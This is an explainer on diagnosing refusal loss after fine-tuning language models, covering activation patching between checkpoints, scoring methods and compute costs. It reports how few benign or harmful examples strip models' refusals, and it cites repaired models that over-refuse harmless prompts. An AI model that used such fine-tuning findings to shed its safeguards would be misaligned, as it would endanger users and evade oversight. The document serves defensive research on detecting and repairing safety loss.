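# Diagnosing safety loss after fine-tuning: what full activation patching costs and what it adds to cheaper tests

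## How fine-tuning removes refusal, and what a diagnosis has to decide

Chat models such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen refuse certain requests, such as how to forge a prescription. Their developers train this behaviour in at a late stage, called alignment, by showing the model examples of refusals or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Further training can undo it. A company that adapts an aligned model to its own work may find that the adapted model answers requests the original refused, even though nothing in the company's data was harmful. *Safety loss* is this fall in a model's refusal of harmful requests, measured on its outputs. The *aligned checkpoint* is the model as saved before the adaptation, and the *damaged checkpoint* is the model after it, if it refuses less.

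Engineers who have both checkpoints can compare their internal states as well as their outputs. The most thorough comparison is activation patching, in which they copy internal states from the aligned checkpoint into the damaged one and check whether refusal returns. Patching takes many runs of the model, and several tests that need less computation are said to find the same things. Whether the extra computation is justified depends on what the engineers need to decide from the diagnosis.

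### Layers, hidden states and weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer has two parts. Attention, which consists of several "heads" running in parallel, carries information from earlier token positions to later ones. A feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. The resulting running sum is the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer and one token position is a *hidden state*. The model uses the final layer's hidden state at the last token position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it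 to the text and repeats the process.

The weights are the numbers by which the layers multiply these vectors. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights, which stay the same from prompt to prompt, while the hidden states change. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and whether the model refuses a request depends on the hidden states those weights produce, so a diagnosis can start from either the weights or the hidden states.

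Fine-tuning is ordinary training on a small set of prompts with desired answers. It makes those answers as probable as it can by looking for the weight change Δθ that minimises the sum, over all examples, of −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ), where θ denotes the aligned model's weights. No term in this sum concerns refusal, so if the data contain no harmful requests, the sum doesn't penalise an update that happens to weaken the model's refusal of them.

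Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a very common alternative, trains far fewer parameters. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + (α/r)BA, where α is a fixed scaling factor and r, the rank, is the number of columns in B. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 16 have 131,072 in total, less than one per cent as many. LoRA also restricts the update to each matrix to at most r independent directions.

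### How much refusal ordinary data removes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first drew wide attention to the problem. They trained two aligned models for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and then gave them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the share of answers with the top score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. They suggested that the model forgets its alignment as it learns something else, and that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness.

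The damage can be much worse. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used only 100 Alpaca examples for fine-tuning. They measured the *attack success rate*, the fraction of harmful prompts to which the model gives an answer that a judge model (here GPT-4o mini) classifies as unsafe. The term comes from jailbreak research but is also used when there is no attack. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate was 6.2% before fine-tuning, 75.4% after full fine-tuning, and 2.4% after fine-tuning with LoRA. The table adds their second model, their larger dataset, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

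| Model and training | Attack success: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | MMLU: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

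The 16% from 2023 and the 75% from 2026 come from different judges and training settings, so the increase doesn't show that newer models are more fragile. Qi and colleagues used Meta's recommended learning rate and a batch size of 128. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate two and a half times as high and made five passes over their 100 examples in batches of 20, about 25 updates in all. In the earlier experiments, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, so some of the 75% is due to the training settings. MMLU fell by nearly 14 points after 100 examples, which is milder than the collapse of refusal but not negligible. After 5,000 examples it was 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had lost much more than its tendency to refuse.

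Choosing the data carefully does not prevent the loss either, because innocuous examples are enough to cause it. One popular explanation is that the loss comes from a minority of examples whose gradients, the directions in which they push the weights, conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples for such conflict by two published methods and trained Llama on the 100 least conflicting under each. Attack success still reached 52.7% with one ranking and 66.7% with the other. It was 76.2% with 100 random examples, which suggests that conflicting examples make the loss worse.

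In the table, LoRA looks like a way to avoid safety loss, and for small datasets it may be. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the low-rank constraint, because the LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size. After Guo and colleagues brought Llama's attack success down to zero with 256 extra safety examples, LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples raised it to 24.5%. Stronger evidence against relying on LoRA comes from Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), whose paper *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* introduces their software library for measuring and repairing safety loss. They trained four models with LoRA for one pass over benign data from up to five fields, and 15 of the 16 resulting checkpoints refused less than their originals, averaged over seven benchmarks. Mathematics data lowered this average by between 0 and 5.6 points. Programming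 data lowered it by 64.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.3 for Qwen3-4B. These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but the spread is large enough that engineers should measure each fine-tuned model instead of guessing from the dataset or the method.

All the open models here are small by 2026 standards, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning removes refusal as easily from the largest ones.

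### What the scorers count

Answers to harmful prompts are commonly scored in one of two ways. In pattern matching, a program looks for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize" near the start of the answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, searched the first 400 characters and also required the text to be reasonably predictable under the original model (a perplexity below 50), which screens out most gibberish. The other method uses a judge, a second language model that reads the prompt and answer and labels the answer safe or unsafe. Pattern matching gives a refusal rate and a judge gives an attack success rate, and the two don't necessarily add up to 100%.

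In data from Lee and colleagues, the pattern matcher and the judge Llama-Guard-3 disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts, or more than one in ten. Most of the models had learned to comply from harmful training examples rather than benign ones, but the scoring problem is the same. In 8,917 of the disagreements, the answer contained no refusal phrase but the judge rated it safe. For example, one model was told to write a program that steals company data, and its answer only repeated the request and added that it was illegal and unethical. That answer doesn't help an attacker, but it contains no refusal phrase that the pattern matcher recognises. The other 736 answers contained a refusal phrase, but the judge rated them unsafe.

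This error can distort comparisons because it is not constant. When Lee and colleagues repeated the harmful training on six models with some layers locked, the share of answers that the judge rated safe but the pattern matcher did not count as refusals rose from 7% to 30%. The refusal rate alone would not have shown that change. Judges also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that four judges, including Llama-Guard-3, performed close to chance against human labels on answers to adversarial prompts. However, the sample included only answers that a different judge had flagged, and none came from models damaged by fine-tuning.

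The choice of prompts matters as much as the scorer. Seth and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, after training on medical data, refused 79.5% of the requests in the standard benchmark HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another standard benchmark. Someone who tested only on HarmBench would have concluded that the model was mildly affected. General benchmarks can also miss specialised harms entirely. When the same researchers fine-tuned a model for credit decisions, its refusal rate on generic harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, while the share of its answers that justified a loan decision by sex, religion or similar attributes rose from 67% to 96%.

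A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is working properly either, since a model that refuses everything also has one. *Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests, and researchers measure it on harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Crude repairs usually cause it as a side effect. One repair that Lee and colleagues tried brought refusal of harmful prompts to 98%, but the repaired model also refused 66% of the harmless ones.

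### The decisions

A diagnosis first has to decide whether fine-tuning has damaged safety at all. A behavioural test is enough for this. It compares the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning on the same harmful and harmless prompts, using more than one benchmark and preferably two scorers, and includes a test of general ability. Examining hidden states adds nothing at this step, because safety loss is defined by the model's outputs.

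Outputs are a poor guide to the kind of damage fine-tuning has done. A model that explains how to pick a lock for a burglary may no longer represent the request as harmful, may still represent the harm but fail to turn that into a refusal, or may have deteriorated in general, losing refusal along with other abilities. Lee and colleagues point out that refusal rates alone cannot separate these cases. MMLU or a similar test can detect general deterioration, but it cannot distinguish the other two cases, and a repair that works for one of them may not work for the other.

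Anyone who wants to repair only part of a model also needs to know which layers, heads or weight matrices the damage acts in. Seth and colleagues arrange the published methods for patching weights by how much of the model they change, from all of it down to single neurons and circuits, and note that the narrower methods depend more on correctly locating the parts responsible for safety.

The last decision is which repair to use, and it may not depend on where the damage is. The guide that Seth and colleagues give to users of their library bases the choice on what a team can access. A team that controls the training can repeat it with a safety constraint. A team that cannot change the weights can adjust hidden states while the model runs. A team with an editable checkpoint and suitable reference models can start with a weight patch that takes seconds, then try more compute-intensive methods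 if the scores are still too low. None of these choices requires knowing which layer is at fault. Seth and colleagues derived this sequence from damage they had produced themselves, and they do not claim to have validated it in general. Still, some repairs, such as brief retraining on a few refusals, do not require locating the damage, so a compute-intensive search for it is worthwhile only if it changes the repair or makes it work better.

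Everything beyond the first decision calls for a view of the model's interior. A customer who fine-tunes through a vendor's interface, without access to weights or hidden states, has to make do with behaviour. For those who do have access there are five tests:

- *Cross-checkpoint activation patching* overwrites a hidden state of the damaged checkpoint with the aligned checkpoint's state on the same prompt and measures how far refusal returns.
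- *Attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate the effect of all such replacements from a few passes through the model.
- A *linear probe* is a simple classifier, trained on hidden states, that tests whether harmful and harmless prompts still differ inside the damaged checkpoint.
- The *direction cosine* compares the two checkpoints' refusal directions, each of which is the difference between the mean hidden states on harmful and on harmless prompts.
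- The *weight difference* is the damaged checkpoint's weights minus the aligned checkpoint's, and its size and structure show what the fine-tuning changed, without a single prompt.

Only activation patching changes the model's computation and tests how its behavior changes as a result. A probe can show that the model still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning can identify a matrix that changed a lot, but neither result establishes that refusal depends on that separation or that matrix.

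## Copying hidden states between checkpoints to find where refusal returns

Researchers mostly use activation patching to study a single model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which takes three runs. In the first, the model processes a "clean" prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the model's hidden states. In the second, the model processes a "corrupted" prompt that differs in one detail, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt, but the researcher replaces one hidden state with the corresponding state from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that state matters for recalling where the landmark is.

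Engineers diagnose safety loss with cross-checkpoint activation patching, which keeps the prompt fixed and varies the weights. *Weight Patching* (2026), which compares specialised models with their base models, distinguishes this method from the single-model procedure because their goals differ.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that a patch can only reveal the parts of a model that handle the difference between the two runs. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), for example, patches states from harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones within the same model. This can find the layers on which the model's refusal depends, but not what a fine-tune changed. Patching between checkpoints responds to everything the fine-tune changed, including style and general ability, so the score has to isolate refusal.

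### The procedure

One checkpoint is the donor, which supplies the state, and the other is the recipient. To restore refusal, engineers take the aligned checkpoint as donor and the damaged one as recipient, and proceed as follows:

1. Convert a harmful prompt into tokens, using the same tokenizer and chat template for both checkpoints, so that every token position matches.
2. Run the donor on the prompt and save its residual stream after some layer ℓ, at one or more positions.
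3. Run the recipient on the same prompt and, when it reaches layer ℓ, overwrite its residual stream at those positions with the saved vectors.
4. Let the recipient's remaining layers continue from the overwritten state.
5. Score the output for refusal.
6. Average the score over many prompts, then repeat for other layers.

Copying hidden states makes sense only if the recipient's upper layers can use the donor's vectors. This is a reasonable assumption for two checkpoints separated by a short fine-tune, but not for two unrelated models of the same size.

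A *layer sweep* patches every layer, or an evenly spaced selection of layers, one at a time. A *component sweep* patches smaller parts, such as single attention heads, neurons or token positions, and takes many more runs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with whole residual-stream states before moving to smaller parts.

Raw scores are hard to compare between models, so Guo and colleagues rescale them. If m is the average refusal score, the effect of patching layer ℓ is

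Effect(ℓ) = (m_patched(ℓ) − m_recipient) / (m_donor − m_recipient).

An effect of 0 means that the patch did not change the score, and 1 means that it transferred the whole difference between the checkpoints. For example, if the damaged checkpoint scores −4, the aligned one +6 and the patched run +1 (invented numbers), the effect is 5/10, or 0.5. The effect can also be below 0 or above 1. If the two checkpoints score almost the same, the denominator is close to zero and the effect becomes unstable, so the formula is useful only after a behavioural test has found a clear loss.

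### Restoring refusal and removing it

Engineers can also patch in the other direction, from the damaged checkpoint into the aligned one, and see whether refusal disappears. This tests whether the aligned state is *necessary* for refusal, while patching the aligned state into the damaged checkpoint tests whether it is *sufficient* to bring refusal back. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that one result doesn't imply the other.

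Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a circuit of three components, in which C produces the behaviour and takes its input from A and B. Suppose that C needs both inputs and the damage affects all three components. Restoring A or B alone does nothing because the other is still damaged, so a component sweep in the restoring direction finds only C. In the removing direction, the sweep finds all three, because damaging any one of them stops the behaviour. If C needs only one of its two inputs, restoring either one works, but removing one has no effect because the other takes over. They cite examples of such backups in real models, where some attention heads take over part of a task when another head fails.

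The two directions can also disagree in a layer sweep. Suppose fine-tuning damaged both the lower and upper layers, and the damage in either was enough to stop refusal. A patch that restores the aligned state would fail until it reached a layer above most of the upper damage, while a patch that removes the aligned state would succeed much earlier, once it carried over the lower damage. An engineer who ran only one of these sweeps would find only one of the two damaged regions.

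### Patching one position or every position

Guo and colleagues patched only the token position from which the model predicts the first token of its answer, and their score also covers only that first token. A *logit* is the raw number a model assigns to a possible next token before converting it into a probability. They listed typical refusal tokens and typical compliance tokens, then subtracted the highest compliance logit from the highest refusal logit. A positive margin means that the answer is more likely to open with a refusal.

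They first trained a checkpoint further on about 10,000 harmful prompts with refusals, which brought its attack success rate on their benchmark to zero. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised this rate to 59.6% in the Llama version and 67.5% in the Qwen version. When they patched the aligned checkpoint's states into the fine-tuned one, the effect grew with depth and was by far the largest at the final layer, where it reached 96.9% of the aligned margin. Patching the fine-tuned checkpoint's final-layer states into the aligned one turned the aligned checkpoint's margin negative.

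Lee and colleagues patched every position and kept patching while the model wrote its answer, a method they call lockstep patching. Both checkpoints first process the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and the program replaces the damaged checkpoint's state after layer ℓ with the aligned checkpoint's state at every position. The patched model then picks the next token. Both checkpoints receive that token, and the program copies the aligned checkpoint's state for the new position across before the damaged checkpoint continues. This cycle repeats for up to 192 tokens. Each checkpoint keeps its own cache of attention data from earlier positions, which the program never copies across. The score is the share of complete answers that contain a recognisable and coherent refusal.

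Lockstep patching at layer ℓ is equivalent to running a hybrid model with the aligned checkpoint's layers up to and including ℓ and the damaged checkpoint's layers above. The layers above ℓ receive only the residual stream from the layers below, so once the aligned state has replaced it at every position and every step, the damaged checkpoint's lower layers cannot affect the answer. A layer sweep tests a series of these hybrids, each with more aligned layers than the last.

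When only the last position is patched, the recipient's upper layers receive an aligned state there, but their attention heads still read damaged states at every earlier position, including the words of the harmful request. The result is therefore not equivalent to joining the aligned model's lower layers to the recipient's upper layers.

### Where refusal returned in six checkpoints

Lee and colleagues applied lockstep patching to six aligned checkpoints, each with 7 to 14 billion weights, from four model families. They damaged the checkpoints with LoRA adapters that changed only the attention matrices. They trained the adapters on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, using three random seeds per setting. For the main sweep, they patched eight layers per model and scored the answers to 40 prompts from AdvBench.

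They report the results between a floor and a ceiling. The *floor* is the damaged checkpoint's refusal rate with no patch, and the *ceiling* is its refusal rate when they patch in the aligned checkpoint's state at the last layer. The *recovery depth* is the shallowest measured layer at which patching brings the refusal rate to at least half the ceiling. When the floor is close to zero, as it was in most of these runs, this is roughly the first layer where the effect in the formula above reaches 0.5.

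As they patched deeper layers, refusal stayed low at first and then rose within a few layers. The table gives recovery depth as a fraction of each model's total depth, averaged over the runs in which training had removed refusal. The last column converts this into a layer number.

| Checkpoint | Layers | Fewest examples that removed refusal | Recovery depth at that number | Recovery depth at 100 examples | Approximate layer at 100 |
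|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 5 | 0.375 | 0.531 | 17 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 32 | 25 | 0.406 | 0.469 | 15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 25 | 0.344 | 0.500 | 16 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 5 (one run) | 0.375 | 0.525 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 10 (two runs) | 0.375 | 0.646 | 31 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 5 | 0.681 | 0.806 | 39 |

With 100 harmful examples, recovery depth ranged from 0.47 to 0.81 of the network, so no rule of thumb about "the middle layers" would have been right for all six checkpoints. Yi-1.5-9B recovered only when four fifths of its layers came from the aligned checkpoint. Recovery depth generally increased with the number of harmful examples. In every checkpoint, it was greater at 100 examples than at the smallest number that removed refusal, although the average did not change between 50 and 100. Lee and colleagues are cautious about this trend because the six checkpoints represent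 only four families, so even complete agreement among them gives a one-sided p-value no lower than 0.0625. The averages also exclude runs in which a small number of examples failed to remove refusal.

The layer numbers are also approximate. The sweep measured eight layers, so it could place the depth only to the nearest three layers in the 32-layer models and the nearest four or five in the larger ones. In Llama, the depth varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about three and a half layers.

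Lee and colleagues measured a second set of Llama runs in more detail, using 100 test prompts and patching at more layers. These runs again used 100 harmful examples and three seeds. Refusal was between 0 and 0.05 after patching at layer 12, between 0.77 and 0.91 at layer 15, and at least 0.90 by layer 18. The recovery depth was 15 for all three seeds, and setting the threshold at a quarter or three quarters of the ceiling instead of half gave the same layer.

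The equivalent hybrid models show what this step means. A hybrid with aligned layers up to 12 complies with nearly all the harmful requests, while one with aligned layers up to 15 refuses most of them. The two differ only in layers 13 to 15. So the fine-tuned changes from layer 13 upward are enough to stop refusal even when everything below is intact, but the changes from layer 16 upward are not. The sweep doesn't show whether layers 0 to 12 also contain enough damage to stop refusal, because every patch at or above layer 12 replaces them. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation, writing that patching one layer "bounds the damage from above only".

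### Ruling out refusals that any patch would cause

Before trusting a recovered refusal, an engineer has to know that the patched state caused it, rather than the patching itself. The simplest control is a *self-patch*, which overwrites a checkpoint's state with an identical copy. The output should stay the same, so any change means there is a mistake in the code. Lee and colleagues included a self-patch in their depth measurements and excluded runs that failed their validity checks.

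A self-patch cannot rule out the possibility that an aligned model responds to any confusing internal state with a generic apology. If it does, a patch with unrelated content would also "restore" refusal. Lee and colleagues tested this on Llama by taking the aligned checkpoint's state from the prompt that the damaged checkpoint was answering, a different harmful prompt, or a harmless prompt. The table shows the range of refusal rates over three seeds.

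| Patched layer | State from the same prompt | State from another harmful prompt | State from a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.03 |
| 14 | 0.15–0.75 | 0.15–0.47 | 0.05–0.10 |
| 18 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.47–0.55 | 0.00–0.07 |
| 23 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.00–0.03 |
| 27 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.00 |

States from harmless prompts never brought refusal above 0.10, so the generic apology is an unlikely explanation. At layers 18 and 23, the state from a different harmful prompt restored about half as much refusal as the matching state, but at layer 27 the two restored equal amounts. Plausibly, the state in the middle layers still holds details of the request that the upper layers use, whereas by layer 27 the aligned checkpoint has already computed the decision to refuse, and the patch transfers that decision whatever the request was.

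Lee and colleagues also tested whether patching could remove refusal, but only for attacks in which they had frozen the lower layers during training. In Llama, copying states from such a damaged checkpoint into the aligned one at layers 28, 30 and 31 reduced refusal from at least 0.93 to zero. Because any fine-tuned donor might disrupt refusal, they repeated the test with a donor trained on harmless data with the same LoRA rank and schedule. Refusal stayed between 0.70 and 0.85. Such a donor is a useful control in any experiment that removes refusal, because a harmless prompt can't show whether the harmful training caused the effect.

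### Why the last layer always scores well

Guo and colleagues take the 96.9% at the final layer as evidence that computation in that layer is the dominant cause of the lost refusal. The figure by itself doesn't support this. After the last layer, a model only normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix to get the logits, so a full-state patch at that point makes the patched model's output nearly the same as the donor's. If fine-tuning hasn't changed the normalisation or the output matrix, the patched model produces the donor's logits exactly, and the effect is 1 wherever the damage is, even if fine-tuning changed only layer 3.

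Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general problem. In the clean run, a component in layer N receives clean input from every earlier layer, so restoring that component can restore the behaviour even if the important step happened earlier. Their toy circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring the answer back, though the head and both words are just as necessary.

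Lee and colleagues use the same fact when they treat the last-layer result as the ceiling. Their LoRA adapters did not change the output matrix, so the ceiling should equal the aligned checkpoint's own refusal rate. In the Llama runs with foreign prompts, the ceiling was 0.93 to 0.95, and the unpatched aligned checkpoint's rate was 0.92 to 0.96. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the missing 3.1% may come from small changes that full fine-tuning made to the final normalisation or the output matrix. The removing direction has the same weakness, because patching the damaged checkpoint's final state into the aligned one reproduces the damaged output, so a negative margin is to be expected.

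The useful information in a layer sweep is the rise in effect from one layer to the next. Suppose an all-position sweep gave an effect of 0.97 at the last layer. An effect of 0.30 at the layer before would mean that something in the last layer was undoing the refusal, while 0.95 would mean that the last layer hardly mattered. Guo and colleagues find that the effect increases with depth and is greatest at the end, which is some evidence of late damage, though their choice of a single position complicates it. The argument for damage in the final layers depends more on their separate evidence from the curvature of the training loss than on the 96.9%.

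### How the choice of score and comparison changes the answer

Zhang and Nanda tested how much patching results depend on decisions that researchers often treat as technical details. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, they patched MLP outputs while the model completed facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They compared the total effect at the last token of the subject's name with the effect at its middle tokens, using two metrics on the same model, prompts and patches. The last token's effect was 4.33 times as large when measured by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer.

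The results also depended on whether the prompt was corrupted by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words or by replacing those words with similar ones. With noise, the peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times as high as with replacement. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the attention heads behind a simple grammatical task in GPT-2 small, they found different sets with the two methods. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in ordinary use. As evidence, they report that heads which normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name gave 0.26 and 0.21 to two names under noise. They recommend replacing words where possible and scoring by logit difference.

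Cross-checkpoint patching needs no corrupted prompt, so there is no need to choose between noise and replacement. But the damaged checkpoint's upper layers still receive unfamiliar input, because they were trained on the output of damaged lower layers. If this mismatch did serious harm, the hybrids would produce gibberish. In the second set of Llama runs, they instead gave coherent refusals to at least 90% of prompts from layer 18 upward, so the mismatch seems tolerable there, though it may not be after a longer fine-tune.

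The choice of score affects both refusal studies. A refusal rate counts each answer as a refusal or not, and Heimersheim and Nanda caution that such all-or-nothing scores jump when a quantity crosses a threshold and show no change otherwise. A model that always picks the most likely token may switch from "Sure" to "I cannot" after a tiny change in logits. The sudden recovery between layers 12 and 15 in Llama could therefore reflect a more gradual strengthening of refusal that crosses the threshold there for most prompts. A refusal rate also cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda found that probability, which has the same lower limit, can miss components that work against the right answer. When the refusal rate is already near zero before patching, a component sweep scored by that rate could likewise miss a head whose aligned state makes refusal even less likely.

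Logit margins change gradually, which helps when many components each contribute a little. However, a patch that merely disrupts the model can weaken its preference for the compliance token and so push a negative margin toward zero. The formula would then give a partial recovery score even though the model is no closer to refusing. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately. A margin at the first token also ignores the rest of the answer, and a model can open with an apology and then comply. Computing several scores adds little compute to the runs, so it makes sense to record the margin to locate changes and the generated refusals to confirm them.

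### Why the two studies point to different layers

Guo and colleagues locate the cause at the very end of the network, while Lee and colleagues see refusal return around the middle in most of their checkpoints. Neither group tried the other's experimental design on its own checkpoints, so any explanation of why the results differ is interpretation. Three differences between the experiments seem relevant.

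The choice of positions probably matters most. When Guo and colleagues patched a middle layer, the layers above it still received the damaged states of the entire prompt, which could pull the last position back toward compliance. Deeper patches would leave fewer layers where that could happen, so the effect should rise slowly and peak at the end even if the important damage were in the middle. The difference in scores would add to the contrast, since a margin can rise gradually over the same layers in which a refusal rate jumps.

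The fine-tuning also differed. Guo and colleagues changed all kinds of weight matrices, using harmless data, and their curvature measurements point to the MLP in the last layer. The adapters in Lee and colleagues' main experiments could not change any MLP, so they could not cause that kind of damage. Both groups could therefore be right about their own checkpoints. However, this difference may not explain much, because Lee and colleagues also trained a Llama adapter that included the MLPs, for five passes over the data instead of three, and patching the full aligned state at layer 18 of 32 still brought refusal to 0.90. That was a single run with harmful data and LoRA, so it doesn't settle what full fine-tuning on harmless data does. The broader damage in Guo and colleagues' experiments could also contribute. Their Llama checkpoint lost 16 points on MMLU along with its refusals, and a patch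 has to compensate for all the changes that affect the answer.

All-position patching on the checkpoints of Guo and colleagues would do much to show whether damage in the upper layers is the main cause of the lost refusal. If patching at layer 15 or 20 restored refusal, the upper layers could not be the main cause. If only patches in the last few layers restored it, the case for late damage would be much stronger.

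### What a successful patch proves

When a full-state patch at layer ℓ restores refusal, the damaged checkpoint's later layers can still produce a refusal from a clean state. Fine-tuning may have changed those layers, as it did in Lee and colleagues' unrestricted runs, but those changes alone don't prevent refusal. A repair therefore doesn't have to retrain the later layers to refuse from scratch. The result covers more of the network when the recovery depth is lower, and none of it when the recovery depth is the last layer, because no later layers remain to be tested.

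Activation patching identifies where information starts to affect behaviour as the model runs, which *Weight Patching* notes can be downstream of the weights responsible. The result therefore does not show that the weights changed most at layer ℓ. A successful patch also does not identify which part of the state was needed. A full state contains everything the aligned checkpoint has computed about the prompt so far, including the topic, the harmfulness of the request and possibly a decision to refuse. Restoring the whole state cannot show whether the damaged checkpoint failed to detect the harm or detected it and failed to act on it. Because the patch works only while both checkpoints are running, it is not a practical repair. Its success also does not guarantee that protecting the layers up to ℓ would have prevented the loss.

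These conclusions also apply only to the kinds of prompts and training tested. Lee and colleagues measured recovery depth only on AdvBench and only after training on harmful examples from one dataset. A company whose model stopped refusing after training on harmless data cannot rely on their layer numbers. It would have to run the sweep on its own pair of checkpoints, with a self-patch and a harmless-prompt control, on more than one set of harmful requests.

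## Counting the compute of each test

Lee and colleagues give no running times for their layer sweeps, but engineers can estimate the compute for any such experiment from the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes. Nearly all of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying hidden states by weights. For each token, the model multiplies every weight by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. A forward pass, which takes a token through all the layers, therefore takes about 2N operations per token in a model with N weights. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about 4N. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math*, a 2023 guide to such estimates, gives both figures. They exclude the step where attention compares tokens with one another, but for prompts of 50 tokens this adds less than 1%.

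This example uses a model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, about the size of Llama-3.1-8B, and 40 harmful prompts of 50 tokens each. A forward pass takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so running the model once over all 2,000 tokens takes 3.2 × 10¹³ operations. According to EleutherAI, well-written training code should always reach about 120 trillion operations per second on an A100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia. At that speed the run takes about a quarter of a second.

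### What each test costs

In the table, P is the number of prompts, T the tokens per prompt, G the tokens generated per answer, L the number of layers and S the number of sites patched one at a time. Each test uses the 40 harmful prompts unless the table gives another number, and every generated answer has 192 tokens, as in Lee and colleagues' sweeps.

| Test | Operations | In the example | What it requires |
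|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe or direction cosine, 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts | 4NPT | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | Hidden states of both checkpoints |
| Attribution patching | 8NPT | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | Hidden states of both, gradients of the damaged one |
| Weight difference with full decomposition | depends on matrix shapes | about 5 × 10¹⁴ | Weights of both, no prompts |
| Behavioural test, 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts | 4NP(T + G) | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | Answers from both |
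| Layer sweep with lockstep patching | 4NLP(T + G) | 9.9 × 10¹⁵ | Both models running, with hidden states open to editing |
| Sweep of every head at every position, scored on one token | 2NSPT | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | Saved states of the aligned checkpoint, editable states in the damaged one |

A probe or a direction cosine needs one forward pass per prompt and checkpoint. That pass yields the hidden states of every layer, so testing all 32 layers takes no more passes than testing one. Fitting the probe adds almost no compute. For 400 prompts and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a thousand fitting steps take less arithmetic than running the model on one token.

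In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts for attribution patching. Patching between checkpoints takes the same number, with one forward pass through the aligned checkpoint and a forward and a backward pass through the damaged one. The total of 8N per token is slightly high, because half of an ordinary backward pass computes gradients for the weights, which attribution patching doesn't use. Careful code can bring the total down to about 6N. Kramár and colleagues also propose a variant that repeats the backward pass once per layer to catch effects that the basic estimate misses. In the example, it would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, more than the behavioural test.

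Computing the weight difference requires no forward pass. Subtracting the two sets of weights takes 8 billion operations, half as many as processing one token. The singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits each matrix of changes into independent directions and ranks them by size, takes far more. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, use it to repair fine-tuned models and give the number of operations for an m by n matrix as proportional to min(m, n)² × max(m, n). Summed over all the matrices in Llama-3.1-8B's layers, this product is 2.8 × 10¹³, and standard algorithms need roughly 10 to 25 times as many operations. Abro and Tahir report that their whole repair runs in minutes on a single GPU for models of 3 and 4 billion weights. After a LoRA fine-tune, the decomposition takes far less computation because a program can work from LoRA's two thin matrices instead of their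 product. At rank 16, decomposing all the attention updates takes fewer operations than processing one token.

The behavioural test takes more compute than any of these signals because the models have to write 400 answers. If a judge model with 8 billion weights then reads the 200 answers to harmful prompts, it adds about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

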